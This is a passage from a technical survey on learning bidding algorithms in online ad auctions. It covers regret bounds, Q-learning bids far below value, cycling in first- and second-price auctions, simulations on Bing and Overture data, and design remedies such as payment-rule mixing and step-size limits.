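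Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, ask how long the seller must wait. They assume that every bidder has low swap regret, a stricter standard than low ordinary regret. Low swap regret means that a bidder could not have gained much by choosing a replacement for each bid amount and using it every time it had bid that amount. The pattern with bids of 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 does not meet this standard, because each bidder would gain by replacing 0 with 0.01.

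With bids in multiples of 1/k and a swap regret of ε per round, average revenue is at least

second-highest value − 3/k − C × ε × k²

for some constant C. With the best general-purpose algorithm, the number of rounds needed to bring the last term below a chosen error δ is of order k⁵/δ². For bids in whole cents up to $1 and an error of 10 cents, that is about 10¹² rounds if constants and logarithms are ignored. At one auction per millisecond, this would take more than 30 years. If all bidders use a specialised algorithm, the order falls to k² × n/δ for n bidders, or 200,000 rounds for two of them. These are upper bounds, and bids converged faster in the experiments by Ipsen and Skoulakis.

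### Two ad slots and bids that climb and collapse

First-price bids can cycle when there is more than one slot, even under a standard low-regret algorithm. Kolumbus and Nisan simulate two bidders that value a click at 1 and compete for two slots, where the lower slot gets half as many clicks as the upper one. Each bidder pays its own bid per click. If the rival bids x, a bidder can take the upper slot for slightly more than x and earn about 1 − x, or bid zero and earn 0.5 from the lower slot. The bidders therefore outbid each other in small steps until their bids reach about 0.5. The bids then drop to near zero and start climbing again.

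The cycle costs the seller little, since revenue is 31% of total welfare compared with 33% at the Nash equilibrium. The seller loses far more once advertisers choose what to report to their software. One advertiser then does best by reporting as high a value as possible and the other by reporting about 54% of its true value, which reduces revenue to 11% of welfare.

### First-price bidding when values vary

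If a bidder's value changes from one auction to the next, it must learn what to bid at each value. In a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids half its value in equilibrium. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so expected revenue is 1/3, the same as in a truthful second-price auction. Feng and colleagues prove that mean-based bidders get within one bid step of this equilibrium with high probability, again after a long phase of random bids.

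Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, do without the random phase. Let α(v) be the bid at value v and α′ its slope. If both bidders adjust each bid in the direction that raises its expected profit, then in the limit of small steps

dα/dt = −v + (v − α)/α′

The first term is the cost of a higher bid, which the bidder pays whenever it wins, with probability v. The second is the profit from additional wins. If both bidders start by bidding a constant share c of their values, the equation reduces to dc/dt = (1 − 2c)/c. The share rises at a rate of 0.5 when c = 0.4, falls at a rate of 0.75 when c = 0.8, and stops changing at c = 1/2.

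Bichler and colleagues prove that the bids themselves converge to the equilibrium for any number of bidders with independent values from the same distribution. The proof requires a continuous starting strategy, bids that never fall as values rise, and bids between zero and the bidder's value. With two bidders, the largest error shrinks exponentially. With n ≥ 3 bidders, it shrinks like t^(−1/(n−2)), where t is elapsed time, so with twelve bidders t must grow about a thousandfold to halve the error. Bidders with low values almost never beat eleven rivals, so they learn very slowly, but they contribute little to revenue.

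The theorem assumes that all bidders share one strategy and update it identically. This is a strong restriction because it rules out differences between bidders. In the three-bidder ring with return targets, differences between the bidders grew into a cycle, while an error shared by all three faded. Bichler and colleagues leave open what happens if first-price bidders learn independently.

Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, calculate numerically which long-run patterns of bids are compatible with independent learners using gradient ascent. In many cases, these patterns approach the equilibrium as the bid steps get finer, even for some value distributions where low regret alone would allow outcomes far from it. The paper does not give a general proof.

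### A first-price cycle that depends on ties

Heymann (2026), in *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, gives a small first-price market in which learning never settles. Two bidders each value the item at 1 with probability 1/3 and at 0 otherwise, and they can bid 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. If they tie, each wins with probability 1/2. Under fictitious play, each bidder chooses the best response to the frequencies of its rival's past bids.

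In equilibrium, a bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with probabilities of 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13. Under fictitious play, both bidders instead use 0.1 for a while, then 0.2, then 0.3, and then return to 0.1. Let s measure how much better 0.2 is than 0.3 at the moment they switch from 0.1 to 0.2, where zero corresponds to the equilibrium. After one full loop, s becomes

12s / (9s + 2)

A small s therefore grows about sixfold per loop. Starting from 0.01, it goes to 0.06, 0.27, 0.74 and 1.02, and approaches 10/9, which corresponds to a stable limit cycle.

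Even the averages do not settle in this market. A best response to all past bids changes more slowly as the record grows, and Heymann's equations imply that each loop of the limit cycle takes six times as many rounds as the one before. Average revenue since the start therefore keeps moving between about 0.111 and 0.144 per auction, while equilibrium revenue is 0.125. A seller that measured revenue over any fixed number of rounds could get a figure that is too high or too low.

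Heymann proves that fictitious play converges if both bidders instead receive nothing when they tie and always bid below their value. With small bid steps, the result is close to an equilibrium of the original auction in many settings. This tie rule is meant for computing equilibria, since a real seller could hardly justify it. Fictitious play does not guarantee low regret, so its cycle does not contradict the revenue bounds for gradient ascent and low swap regret.

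### Q-learning and bids far below value

The best-known evidence of low revenue in first-price auctions comes from simulations in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022). Two bidders each value an item at 1 and can bid any multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95. In a single auction, the only equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95, whether the winner pays the highest or the second-highest bid.

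The bidders use Q-learning, a standard algorithm from reinforcement learning. It keeps an estimate Q(b) of the present and future profit from each bid b. In its usual form, it updates the estimate for the bid it has just used:

Q(b, next) = (1 − a) × Q(b) + a × (profit + δ × highest Q)

where a sets the weight of new experience and δ the weight of future profit. Most of the time the bidder uses the bid with the highest estimate, and occasionally it tries another at random.

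Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. Second-price bids converged to the equilibrium, but first-price bids ended up at 0.24 on average.

They trace the difference to what happens after one bidder breaks away from a shared low bid. If both bid 0.2, each earns 0.4 on average. In a second-price auction, a bidder that raises its bid to any higher level wins for 0.2 and earns 0.8, so it has no reason to return to 0.2. In a first-price auction, it learns to bid 0.25, the lowest bid that wins. Its rival, which now earns nothing, tries other bids until the two match again. Because the winner has stayed low, they tend to match at a low bid.

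Stale estimates also keep first-price bids low. Two bidders who both bid 0.3 earn 0.35 each on average, but only 0.3 each if both bid 0.4. After they move up to 0.4, their estimates still favour 0.3, so they tend to return to it. If the platform reveals the lowest bid that would have won, as Google began to do when it switched to first-price auctions, the bidders can also update their estimates for bids they did not use. The estimate for 0.3 then falls, because 0.3 would have lost to 0.4, and bids rise to competitive levels. Adding a third bidder raises revenue but does not remove the problem.

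These results seem to reverse the ranking by Kolumbus and Nisan, whose learners produced less revenue than expected in second-price auctions and the expected amount in first-price ones. The two studies are compatible for second-price auctions because the Q-learners have equal values, so neither is a permanent runner-up with nothing to gain. For first-price auctions, the results differ because the algorithms differ. On the same grid, the theorem by Deng and colleagues implies that two mean-based bidders end up bidding 0.90 or 0.95. A mean-based algorithm judges each bid by what it would have earned in every past round, so it cannot keep an outdated estimate of 0.3. Revealing the lowest winning bid gives Q-learning much of the same information about what other bids would have earned.

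### Bidders that maximise return on investment

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* offers an explanation for low first-price revenue that involves neither collusion nor mistakes. It considers bidders that maximise return on investment, defined as (v − p)/p for an impression worth v and won at price p, and zero for an impression lost. Such a bidder puts more weight on low prices than a profit maximiser does. For an impression worth 1, the profit is three times the price when the price is 0.25, but only equal to the price when it is 0.5.

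In a second-price auction, both kinds of bidder do best by bidding their values. In a first-price auction with a reserve price r and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, two return maximisers bid

v / (1 + ln(v/r))

in equilibrium. With r = 0.05, a bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.25, and a profit maximiser would bid 0.50. Applying the paper's formulas at this reserve price gives the following revenue per auction:

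| Bidders | Second-price, or first-price with profit maximisers | First-price with return maximisers | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.336 | 0.184 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.388 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 6% |

Return maximisers keep their first-price bids low because an expensive impression adds little to their total return. Value maximisers with return targets raise their first-price bids to their full values, scaled by the target. The industry uses "ROI" for both goals, although they have opposite effects on first-price revenue.

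The paper then tests whether learning bidders reach the equilibrium. In each of ten simulation runs, three bidders take part in ten million auctions, with new values in each auction. Values and bids are multiples of 0.05, and the reserve price is 0.05. The bidders use one of three standard algorithms (ε-greedy, Exp3 or Thompson sampling) and observe only their own results. In both auction formats, average revenue matches the equilibrium prediction, and the bidders do not systematically bid below the equilibrium.

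### Collusion, slow learning or the choice of algorithm

Economists usually call low prices tacit collusion when bidders sustain them by punishing anyone who competes. The Q-learners cannot punish competitors, because they keep no record of who bid what. Banchio and Skrzypacz use the term more loosely for bids well below value, which cost the platform the same revenue whether or not punishment sustains them.

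Regret helps to tell the explanations apart. Two Q-learners that have both settled on a bid of 0.2 earn 0.4 each, but either could earn 0.75 by bidding 0.25 while the other stays at 0.2. They have not learned the more profitable bid, so a better algorithm or better information should raise the price. The runner-up in a second-price auction and the return maximisers in equilibrium cannot do better by changing their bids. More learning would therefore not change those bids, although a different auction or more competition might.

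Slow learning is harder to rule out as an explanation for the low Q-learning bids. The bids stay low when the bidders never stop experimenting, which suggests that the low bids are not just temporary. But Kolumbus and Nisan found that convergence in first-price auctions was exceptionally slow when bidders had equal values, as the Q-learners do.

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) warns that design advice based on the low first-price bids may be misleading if those bids are specific to Q-learning. But Q-learning does not always produce them. Feng and colleagues also tested deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the profit from each bid, with two bidders whose values changed every round. Both bidders learned to bid about half their value in first-price auctions, as in equilibrium.

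Limited information does not always produce them either, since the learners in the display advertising study saw only their own results. Both experiments drew new values in every round, while Banchio and Skrzypacz kept values constant. When values vary, a rival's bids spread over a range, so a slightly higher bid regularly wins extra auctions, and two bidders have no single low bid to return to. Constant values are therefore plausibly part of the cause, but the experiments also differ in their algorithms, length and number of bidders, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of constant values.

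## Simulations on platform data and records of real auctions

Those experiments used invented markets, with values drawn from simple distributions. With platform data, researchers can test bidding algorithms against the values, budgets and competition of actual advertisers, and records of past auctions show how real bids moved. Bidding appears stable in simulations built on platform data, while the clearest recorded cycles come from early search auctions, where bidding worked quite differently from today's pacing.

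### A week of Bing auctions

Gaitonde and colleagues tested gradient pacing, the additive rule behind their welfare guarantee, on data from Microsoft's Bing advertising platform. The data cover one segment of the North American market over seven days in April 2022. They include campaign budgets and a random sample of about 2.4 million auctions, with each auction's participating campaigns, bids and predicted click rates.

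In the simulation, every campaign with at least 1,000 auctions uses the same bidding algorithm, and they all adapt at the same time. Smaller campaigns repeat their original bids. A campaign's value for an impression is proportional to its predicted click rate, and the highest bid wins a single slot. Each campaign's step size is proportional to 1/√T, where T is its number of auctions.

To measure how regret grows, Gaitonde and colleagues replayed the week up to 100 times, each time with a random half of the auctions. They compared each campaign with its best fixed multiplier in hindsight and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of regret against the logarithm of the number of auctions. A slope of α means that regret grows like T^α. They did this for gradient pacing and three other algorithms:

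| Algorithm | Second-price: α for profit | Second-price: α for value | Second-price: liquid welfare | First-price: α for value | First-price: liquid welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient pacing | 0.584 | 0.573 | 22.84 | 0.540 | 23.42 |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 0.584 | 0.574 | 22.84 | 0.538 | 23.41 |
| Adam | 0.581 | 0.565 | 22.65 | 0.547 | 23.15 |
| Multiplicative updating | 0.684 | 0.679 | 22.60 | 0.692 | 23.14 |

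Regret under gradient pacing grows more slowly than T^(3/5) in every case. At α = 0.573, a hundredfold increase in auctions multiplies total regret by 14, so regret per auction falls by 86%. The fitted line pools campaigns of different sizes and lengths, so its slope partly reflects differences between campaigns and may not hold for each one.

The Bing results contrast sharply with those from the three-bidder ring that Yang and colleagues simulated, where step sizes proportional to 1/√T left every bidder with regret that grew linearly. They proved that no fast method gives all bidders low regret in every market, but the Bing results suggest that a fast method can do so in at least one real market.

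The study reports regret and welfare but not whether the multipliers settle, though low regret is some indirect evidence that they do. For budgeted profit maximisers in second-price auctions, Yang and colleagues showed that regret is at least proportional to the total squared distance of the dual variable μ from its average, if the bidder faces enough impressions at closely spaced prices. If regret grows like T^0.584, the average squared distance can be at most of order T^(−0.416), so a hundredfold longer run lowers this bound by about 85%. In a typical campaign of this kind, μ therefore cannot have followed a cycle of constant size, although it could have in individual campaigns.

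### Why multiplicative updating came last

Optimistic gradient descent forecasts the next error as twice the latest error minus the previous one, and uses that forecast in place of the latest error. On the Bing data this made no significant difference. Adam, a method popular for training neural networks, averages past errors and scales its steps by the errors' typical size. Its regret grew slightly more slowly in second-price auctions but was higher in absolute terms over the run lengths in the data, and its liquid welfare was about 1% lower than gradient pacing's. Gaitonde and colleagues suggest that Adam needs time to tune itself, which hurts campaigns with few auctions.

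Regret grew much faster under multiplicative updating than under the other algorithms. Multiplicative updating also produced 1.1% less liquid welfare than gradient pacing in second-price auctions and 1.2% less in first-price auctions, even though Gaitonde and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately for each payment rule.

The Bing study uses the fixed-factor rule of Borgs and colleagues, which changes μ by a factor of 1 + ε depending only on the sign of the error. Its result therefore does not carry over to the exponential update, m × exp(η × error), which is the subject of the earlier proofs of chaos. The sign is informative when the error is measured over a whole day, as in the original version of the rule, but after a single auction it shows little more than whether the bidder won.

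Suppose a bidder plans to spend 1 cent per auction and impressions cost 20 cents, so it should win one auction in 20. If it applies the fixed-factor rule after every auction, it raises μ after each win and lowers it by the same factor after each loss. These changes balance only when it wins half of its auctions, which would cost ten times its planned spend. A smaller ε slows this drift but does not remove it. The exponential update would weight the 19-cent overspend after a win 19 times as heavily as the 1-cent underspend after a loss, so it would balance at one win in 20. The poor result may therefore come from ignoring the size of the error rather than from changing μ by percentages.

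The gap in liquid welfare is much smaller than the gap in regret. Much of what one campaign loses by bidding badly apparently goes to another that values the impression almost as highly. The welfare figures are in normalised units, so they can be used to rank the algorithms but not to judge how close any came to the optimum.

### Starting from a computed equilibrium

An algorithm can also do badly because it starts far from equilibrium and takes too long to get there. Conitzer and colleagues tested whether a better starting point helps. They built 50 cases, each from one hour of bids from one country, and kept the ten bidders that took part in the most auctions. They grouped auctions with similar values into 8 to 15 clusters and treated each cluster as one item, to make the market small enough for an exact solver. The solver found equilibria within its five-minute limits in 43 of the 50 cases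 when there were 8 clusters, but in only 15 cases when there were 15 clusters.

Next they ran gradient pacing on the original, unclustered auctions. In some runs all multipliers started at the same constant, such as 0.5, and in others they started at equilibrium values from the clustered market. Of the step sizes they tried, the worst one for the equilibrium start gave lower regret than the best one for any constant start. Eight clusters were enough, and 15 brought no improvement, so a platform would not need a detailed model of the market to find useful starting values.

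The constant starts were very sensitive to the step size, and multipliers that started low often had not reached their equilibrium values when the run ended, so at least part of the regret came from slow adjustment rather than cycling. Smaller steps protect bidders from overshooting but make adjustment even slower.

Conitzer and colleagues also checked whether bidders that start at an equilibrium stay there. In 20 randomly generated markets, with 50 copies of each item, the share of an item that a bidder won was always within 0.07 of its equilibrium share, and usually within 0.02. In one market, where three bidders shared an item in equilibrium, their bids kept crossing each other close to the price, but each bidder won about its equilibrium share. Bids near an equilibrium may therefore keep changing even though the outcome is nearly constant.

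This check was not very demanding. The step size was only 0.0001, and the other generated markets in the study had at most 14 items. In a market of that size, μ could change by only about 0.07 over the whole run, so the bidders had little chance to leave an unstable equilibrium. However, Conitzer and colleagues report similar results for other settings.

### Sawtooth bids in early search auctions

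Bidding cycles are easy to see in the records of Overture, a search advertising company that later became part of Yahoo. It sold ad positions by first-price auction, and advertisers could change their bids at any time. In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) examined all bids in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets between June 2002 and June 2003.

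They explain the cycles with an example of two advertisers, one that values a click at 60 cents and one that values it at 80 cents. Each can take the top position by bidding a cent more than the other, so both bids climb. When the higher-value advertiser bids 61 cents, the other cannot profitably outbid it and drops to the minimum bid of 5 cents, which still wins the second position. The higher-value advertiser then needs to bid only 6 cents to stay on top, and the climb begins again.

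Overture offered an autobidder that raised a bid in one-cent steps up to the advertiser's limit and lowered it whenever a lower bid would keep the same position. When two advertisers used such software, their bids rose gradually and then dropped suddenly, in a sawtooth pattern that sometimes repeated several times a day. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern in most keywords and at most times.

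Each advertiser's autobidder reacted to the rival's latest bid rather than pacing a budget, and the payment rule rewarded the advertiser for bidding just above that bid. Kolumbus and Nisan later found the same climb and collapse in their simulation of two ad positions. The Overture records therefore confirm that automated bids in a real market can cycle for months, but they are not evidence for the price-pressure cycles of the three-bidder ring, which would stop under first-price payments.

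With a single ad position and bids that climb evenly from 5 to 60 cents, the average price would be 32.5 cents, compared with 60 cents in a second-price auction with truthful bids. Overture's actual loss, if any, was much smaller. Edelman and Ostrovsky took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value, and calculated what Overture would have earned from truthful bids in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction. This auction extends the second-price auction to several positions, and each winner pays for the value that its presence takes from others. They assumed that an ad in second position gets 78% as many clicks as one in first, and an ad in tenth position 8%.

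| Keywords | Average ratio of estimated to actual revenue | Middle half of keywords |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.81 |
| Popular (ten or more bidders on average) | 1.07 | 1.02 to 1.12 |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, Overture would have earned an estimated 7% more on popular keywords but a third less on the average keyword. Edelman and Ostrovsky consider the popular keywords more relevant because the number of bidders was growing. They also describe their estimates as lower bounds, since an advertiser's value may exceed its highest bid. But the comparison both changes the payment rule and ends the cycling, so the estimates do not measure the effect of cycling alone. With few bidders, winners pay little under this rule because each displaces little value from other bidders, and this can outweigh any revenue gain from steadier bids.

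The cycles also reduced efficiency. When two advertisers competed for the top position, the one that valued it more held it only about half the time.

### Did the cycles survive second-price rules?

By 2005 both Google and Yahoo had moved to rules based on the second price. Edelman and Ostrovsky no longer had access to bids, so they recorded the ad rankings for ten keywords about every seven minutes for nearly two weeks. Across all the keywords, a new advertiser took the top position after a median of 14 minutes on each search engine. On Yahoo, two websites repeatedly replaced each other at the top for "mesothelioma", while one advertiser kept the top position for "car rent" throughout.

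The value of a click to an advertiser is unlikely to change every 14 minutes, so a natural explanation for the changes in ranking is that bidders are reacting to one another. But rankings can also change if a platform enters an advertiser in only some auctions to slow its spending, or tests different orders of ads. Edelman and Ostrovsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out technical causes without data on the bids.

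Zhang and Feng (2011), in *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising*, had bid data for only two keywords. The data for one came from Overture's first-price auctions in 2002 and included 1,800 bid changes by 49 advertisers. The data for the other came from the Chinese search engine Baidu, which used second-price auctions, and covered about twelve weeks in 2009.

They also explain why bids might cycle under second-price rules. A bidder in second position can raise its rival's cost by bidding one cent below the rival's bid, and pays nothing extra for doing so. This tactic is known as bid jamming. In their model, cycles are less likely if one bidder's value is far above the other's, because that bidder can hold the top position. They are also less likely if the two positions attract similar numbers of clicks, because the top position is then worth little more than the second.

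Zhang and Feng measured the cycles with a Markov switching regression. It assumes that the market is always in one of two hidden states, escalating or collapsing. For each state, it estimates how a bid depends on the bids before it, along with the probability of switching to the other state. An escalating phase lasted about 17 bids at Overture and 7 at Baidu, and a collapse took about one bid at each. They multiplied the number of bids in a full cycle by the median time between bids and estimated that a cycle lasted 29 hours at Overture and 8 hours at Baidu. They did not estimate an effect on revenue.

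The conversion into hours is uncertain because the gaps between bids are very uneven, with a mean about three times the median. With the mean gap, the cycles would last about 85 hours at Overture and 28 hours at Baidu. The rises and collapses are clearer evidence than any particular cycle length.

### When display exchanges switched to first price

Around 2019, many display ad exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions. Researchers can use this switch as a natural experiment to measure how quickly a market reaches a new equilibrium.

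*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) uses an exchange where publishers switched auction formats at different times to compare those that had switched with those that had not. The price per impression jumped immediately after a switch. According to a summary in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions* (Alcobendas and Zeithammer, 2023), the price returned to its earlier level within about 60 days, which Goke and colleagues interpreted as bidders gradually learning to bid less.

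Alcobendas and Zeithammer studied a different platform that switched all at once in early 2019. They used the same publisher's sites in foreign markets, which switched later, to estimate what a large US website would have earned without the switch. Revenue was above this estimate for about four weeks, although the difference was statistically significant only in the second and third. From the fifth week on, they detected no difference.

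Individual bids adjusted less than this apparent convergence in little more than a month would suggest. Alcobendas and Zeithammer followed ads that the same bidder kept placing in the same position on the same page. Bids for these ads fell by only about 5% on average, which was too little for most of them given the competition they faced. Three months after the switch, bids for about three quarters of the ads were still too high and showed no downward trend.

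Total revenue had therefore returned to normal even though these bidders had not adjusted. Other bidders may have changed their bids or left, or the same bidders may have adjusted their bids only for new ads. Alcobendas and Zeithammer stress that their sample of long-running ads does not represent the whole market, but it is enough to show that stable revenue does not prove that bidders have reached an equilibrium.

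Not every seller gained from the switch, even temporarily. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* notes that some exchanges reported significant losses. It adds that such reports are hard to interpret because advertising spending changes with the economy, and demand may have moved between exchanges as they switched at different times.

### Inferring values without assuming equilibrium

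An outside observer needs to know a bidder's value to judge whether its bid is too high. Economists usually infer the value by assuming that the observed bids form an equilibrium, which would be circular in a study of whether they do. Alcobendas and Zeithammer make the weaker assumption that each bidder prefers the bid it made to any lower bid, given how often each bid would win.

Let F(b) be the probability that a bid of b wins, estimated from the rival bids in similar auctions. In a first-price auction, a bidder with value v expects a profit of (v − b) × F(b). If it prefers b to a lower bid b′, then

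v ≥ (b × F(b) − b′ × F(b′)) / (F(b) − F(b′))

Suppose that under first-price rules a bid of $2.00 wins half the time and a bid of $1.80 wins 45% of the time. The higher bid makes sense only if the advertiser values the impression at no less than (1.00 − 0.81) / 0.05 = $3.80. If the same advertiser had bid $2.90 for this impression under second-price rules, where bidding one's value is optimal, its value would seem to have jumped by 31% on the day of the switch to first-price rules. Alcobendas and Zeithammer found an apparent jump of at least 30% for the average ad. They conclude that the bids were too high, because a sudden change in values is implausible.

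Low regret can take the place of this assumption, an approach that Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos proposed in 2015. Suppose a bidder won 300 first-price auctions for $600 in total. A fixed bid of $3 would have won 500 of the same auctions for $1,500, and a fixed bid of $1 would have won 100 for $100. If the bidder's total regret is at most $50, then

- the extra 200 wins at $3 cannot have been worth more than $900 + $50, so v is at most $4.75
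- the 200 wins it would have given up at $1 must have been worth at least $500 − $50, so v is at least $2.25.

This calculation does not depend on the order of the bids, so it works equally well for steady and cycling bids. Allowing more regret widens the range of possible values.

Both methods assume that bidders maximise profit. A value maximiser may reasonably make bids that look too high by this standard, so part of the apparent overbidding after 2019 could reflect advertisers' goals rather than slow learning. A fixed budget would not easily explain the overbidding, because most of the ads in the study bought more impressions after the switch while prices also rose. Budgets also make it harder to infer values from bids, since a bid of $2 in a second-price auction may come from a value of $2, or from a value of $4 and a pacing multiplier of 0.5.

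### What bidding records cannot yet separate

Bids in a live market may go up and down because autobidders keep reacting to each other, but daily traffic, changing budgets or deliberate schedules can produce similar patterns.

Zhang and Feng argue against their first two alternatives to strategic bidding, autobidders and outside shocks. Autobidders would usually return at fixed intervals, which the data do not show, and a change in demand would not make bidders adjust one after another. But a daily rhythm is hard to rule out on their evidence, because their regression controls for the day of the week and the month but not the hour of the day. Their estimate for Overture is also close to a full day, as is the estimate for Baidu if one uses the mean gap between bids.

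Some advertisers also vary their bids according to a rule of their own, such as raising them every morning, so their bids keep changing even without a rival. Shi and Dong (2014), in *The Effects of Bid Pulsing on Keyword Performance in Search Engines*, found that around 60% of advertisers in one category of Yahoo keywords changed their bids frequently.

*Time-Varyingness in Auction Breaks Revenue Equivalence* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2026) points to daily and weekly cycles in several auction datasets and studies bidders that must keep up with them. In a first-price auction, the best bid changes whenever rivals' values do, so bidders that learn from experience lag behind.

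Their model has a simple form for two bidders with values spread evenly between a and a + Δ. In equilibrium each bids (a + v)/2. The bidders do not know a, so they use an estimate x, which changes at the rate

dx/dt = (a − x) / (2Δ)

The estimate moves faster when values lie close together, because a slightly higher bid then wins more auctions. Suppose values lie between $2 and $3 at night and between $3 and $5 during the day, and learning is slow compared with this daily change. The estimate then stays near $2.33, below the average a of $2.50. The seller earns about $2.50 per auction at night and $3.33 during the day, an average of $2.92, compared with $3.00 in equilibrium. If values were instead more spread out when they were low, the seller would earn more than in equilibrium.

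In this example, revenue differs from the equilibrium forecast and rises and falls every day, but the algorithms would settle if traffic stopped changing. An outside observer could easily mistake these daily swings for a cycle caused by the algorithms themselves.

A platform could distinguish a cycle that the algorithms create from a daily rhythm by halving every bidder's step size. When steps are small, this roughly doubles the length of the algorithms' cycle, but a daily rhythm still takes 24 hours. Replaying logged auctions in random order would remove the daily rhythm and leave any cycle between the algorithms. Platforms also have records of budget changes, which are harder for outsiders to account for because normally only the advertiser and the platform see them.

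### Why the simulations look calm

Published descriptions of live pacing systems mostly cover single campaigns. Afiouni and Kroer cite accounts of LinkedIn's automated bidding system and Twitter's pacing service. Such systems usually combine a plan that spreads the budget over the campaign with a feedback controller that keeps spending close to the plan.

Afiouni and Kroer suggest that these controllers may work well in practice because close competition makes own-spend dominance hold. Based on their model, they expect trouble where an advertiser wins by a wide margin over much weaker rivals, but they do not report an actual incident. The known instability in deployed designs occurs within a single bidder, when separate systems for its budget and its return target work against each other.

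Close competition is a plausible reason for the low regret in the Bing simulation too. Unlike a bidder in the three-bidder ring, a Bing campaign faces changing sets of rivals with different click rates, so a small change in its multiplier will usually win or lose some impressions. This variation also makes the campaign's profit curve as its multiplier changes, and that curvature links low regret to steady bids.

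The design of the simulations also contributes. In the Bing study, campaigns with fewer than 1,000 auctions keep their recorded bids, so some prices do not react to anything and the feedback between the other campaigns is weaker. Gaitonde and colleagues also set each campaign's initial μ in inverse proportion to its planned spend, which gives campaigns with small budgets lower initial bids. They choose the remaining settings by grid search, as Conitzer and colleagues do. A search for low regret tends to discard step sizes that make bids swing, whereas a live platform must choose its settings before it sees the traffic.

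Both studies also simulate only budgets, which leaves out some of the conditions under which cycles are most likely. They do not test value maximisers with return targets, which are the bidders in most of the constructed cycles and in the chaotic markets. A small group of cycling campaigns could also go unnoticed in the pooled results, because a few advertisers in a thinly contested niche would barely change total liquid welfare or the slope of a line fitted to all campaigns. Finding them would require plotting each campaign's multiplier over time, starting with campaigns that win most of their impressions by a wide margin.

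## What an auction designer can change

A platform that finds campaigns whose bids keep swinging can change how winners pay, how its own autobidders adjust, and which impressions it sells together. It can also make part of the allocation random. Each change reduces revenue, speed or accuracy in matching ads to users, and each addresses only some causes of instability.

### The payment rule

Charging winners partly by their own bids weakens the price pressure behind the three-bidder cycle. In the simulations by Paes Leme and colleagues, a first-price share of about 15% was enough. For bidders with budgets, the formulas of Afiouni and Kroer imply a share that works in any fluid market. Let P be what a bidder pays for its impressions under second-price rules, and F what it would pay at the same bids under first-price rules. With a first-price share of f, the bidder's own multiplier affects its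 spending more than all its rivals' multipliers combined whenever

f > P / (P + F)

P never exceeds F, so a share just above one half is always enough. A bidder that wins at a price of half its bid needs a share just over one third, and one that wins at a tenth of its bid needs about 9%. The campaigns with the widest margins, which are the most prone to cycling, therefore need the smallest change.

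This reasoning assumes that every bidder sets its bids by multiplying all its values by the same factor. But when the price a winner pays depends partly on its own bid, a bidder that maximises profit gains by bidding below its value, and outside software may start outbidding rivals by a cent at a time, as it did at Overture. The remedy is therefore safest where the platform's own autobidders place most of the bids.

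### Step sizes and limits on multipliers

The largest safe step size for a budgeted bidder is 1 divided by the maximum rate at which its spending changes with its own log multiplier. A platform can estimate this rate from its logs, because it depends on how much the bidder spends on narrow wins. Suppose a campaign spends $1,000 a day, $20 of it on impressions it won by less than 1%. The rate is then about $20 / 0.01 = $2,000, and the step size should be at most 1/2,000 per dollar. At that limit, an overspend of $100 lowers bids by about 5%. The estimate applies only to current bids, so the platform needs a safety margin.

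Using the same step-size limit for all campaigns would be slow. Suppose responses range from $100 to $2,000, and rivals' combined effect on a bidder is at most 80% of its own. With a shared step size of 1/2,000, Afiouni and Kroer's theorem guarantees only that the largest distance from equilibrium shrinks by 1% per update, so halving it could take 69 updates. Their proof also works if each campaign has its own limit. If each campaign's response stays roughly constant, the distance then shrinks by about 20% per update and halves in about three updates. Smaller steps prevent overshooting but only slow a cycle caused by price pressure.

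An auction designer can set a lower limit on the multiplier without hurting the bidder. Yang and colleagues note that a budgeted profit maximiser never needs a multiplier below its planned spend per auction divided by its highest value. If it plans to spend 10 cents per auction and its highest value is $2, this limit is 0.05. At that multiplier it never bids more than 10 cents, so it cannot overspend even if it wins every auction.

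An upper limit for bidders with return targets can reduce the auction's revenue or the value the bidders win. In the three-bidder ring, a cap of 1.5 stops the cycle. Each bidder pays at most 1.5 for an item worth 2, so all three multipliers rise to the cap and stay there. The bidders win the same items as at the balanced point, but revenue is 4.5 per round instead of 6. In the earlier four-item example, a cap of 1.1 would keep the bidder from winning item C and reduce the bidder's total value from 15 to 8.

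### Coordinated starting points

Conitzer and colleagues found that starting multipliers at a roughly computed equilibrium reduces regret. Afiouni and Kroer identify a much simpler start for markets where each rival's bids displace at least as much of a bidder's spending as they add through higher prices. All multipliers can start at 1, and best responses then lower them step by step to the equilibrium without overshooting. Campaigns overspend at first, so this method suits a simulation before launch better than a live start.

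No starting point can keep bids at an unstable equilibrium. In the earlier market with two equilibria, bidders with budgets of $5.50 won $200 of value when both multipliers were 0.55. If they use the additive update in small steps, a tiny lead by either bidder raises the other's costs and keeps growing until the market reaches the other equilibrium, where the bidders win $159.50.

### Pooling or splitting thin segments

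When a single multiplier covers both a busy segment and a thin one, an advertiser's spending in the busy segment can steady its bids in the thin one. Afiouni and Kroer's condition requires a weighted average across rivals to exceed one half. For each rival, the value averaged is the displacement effect divided by the price effect, capped at 1, and the weight is the spending whose price that rival sets.

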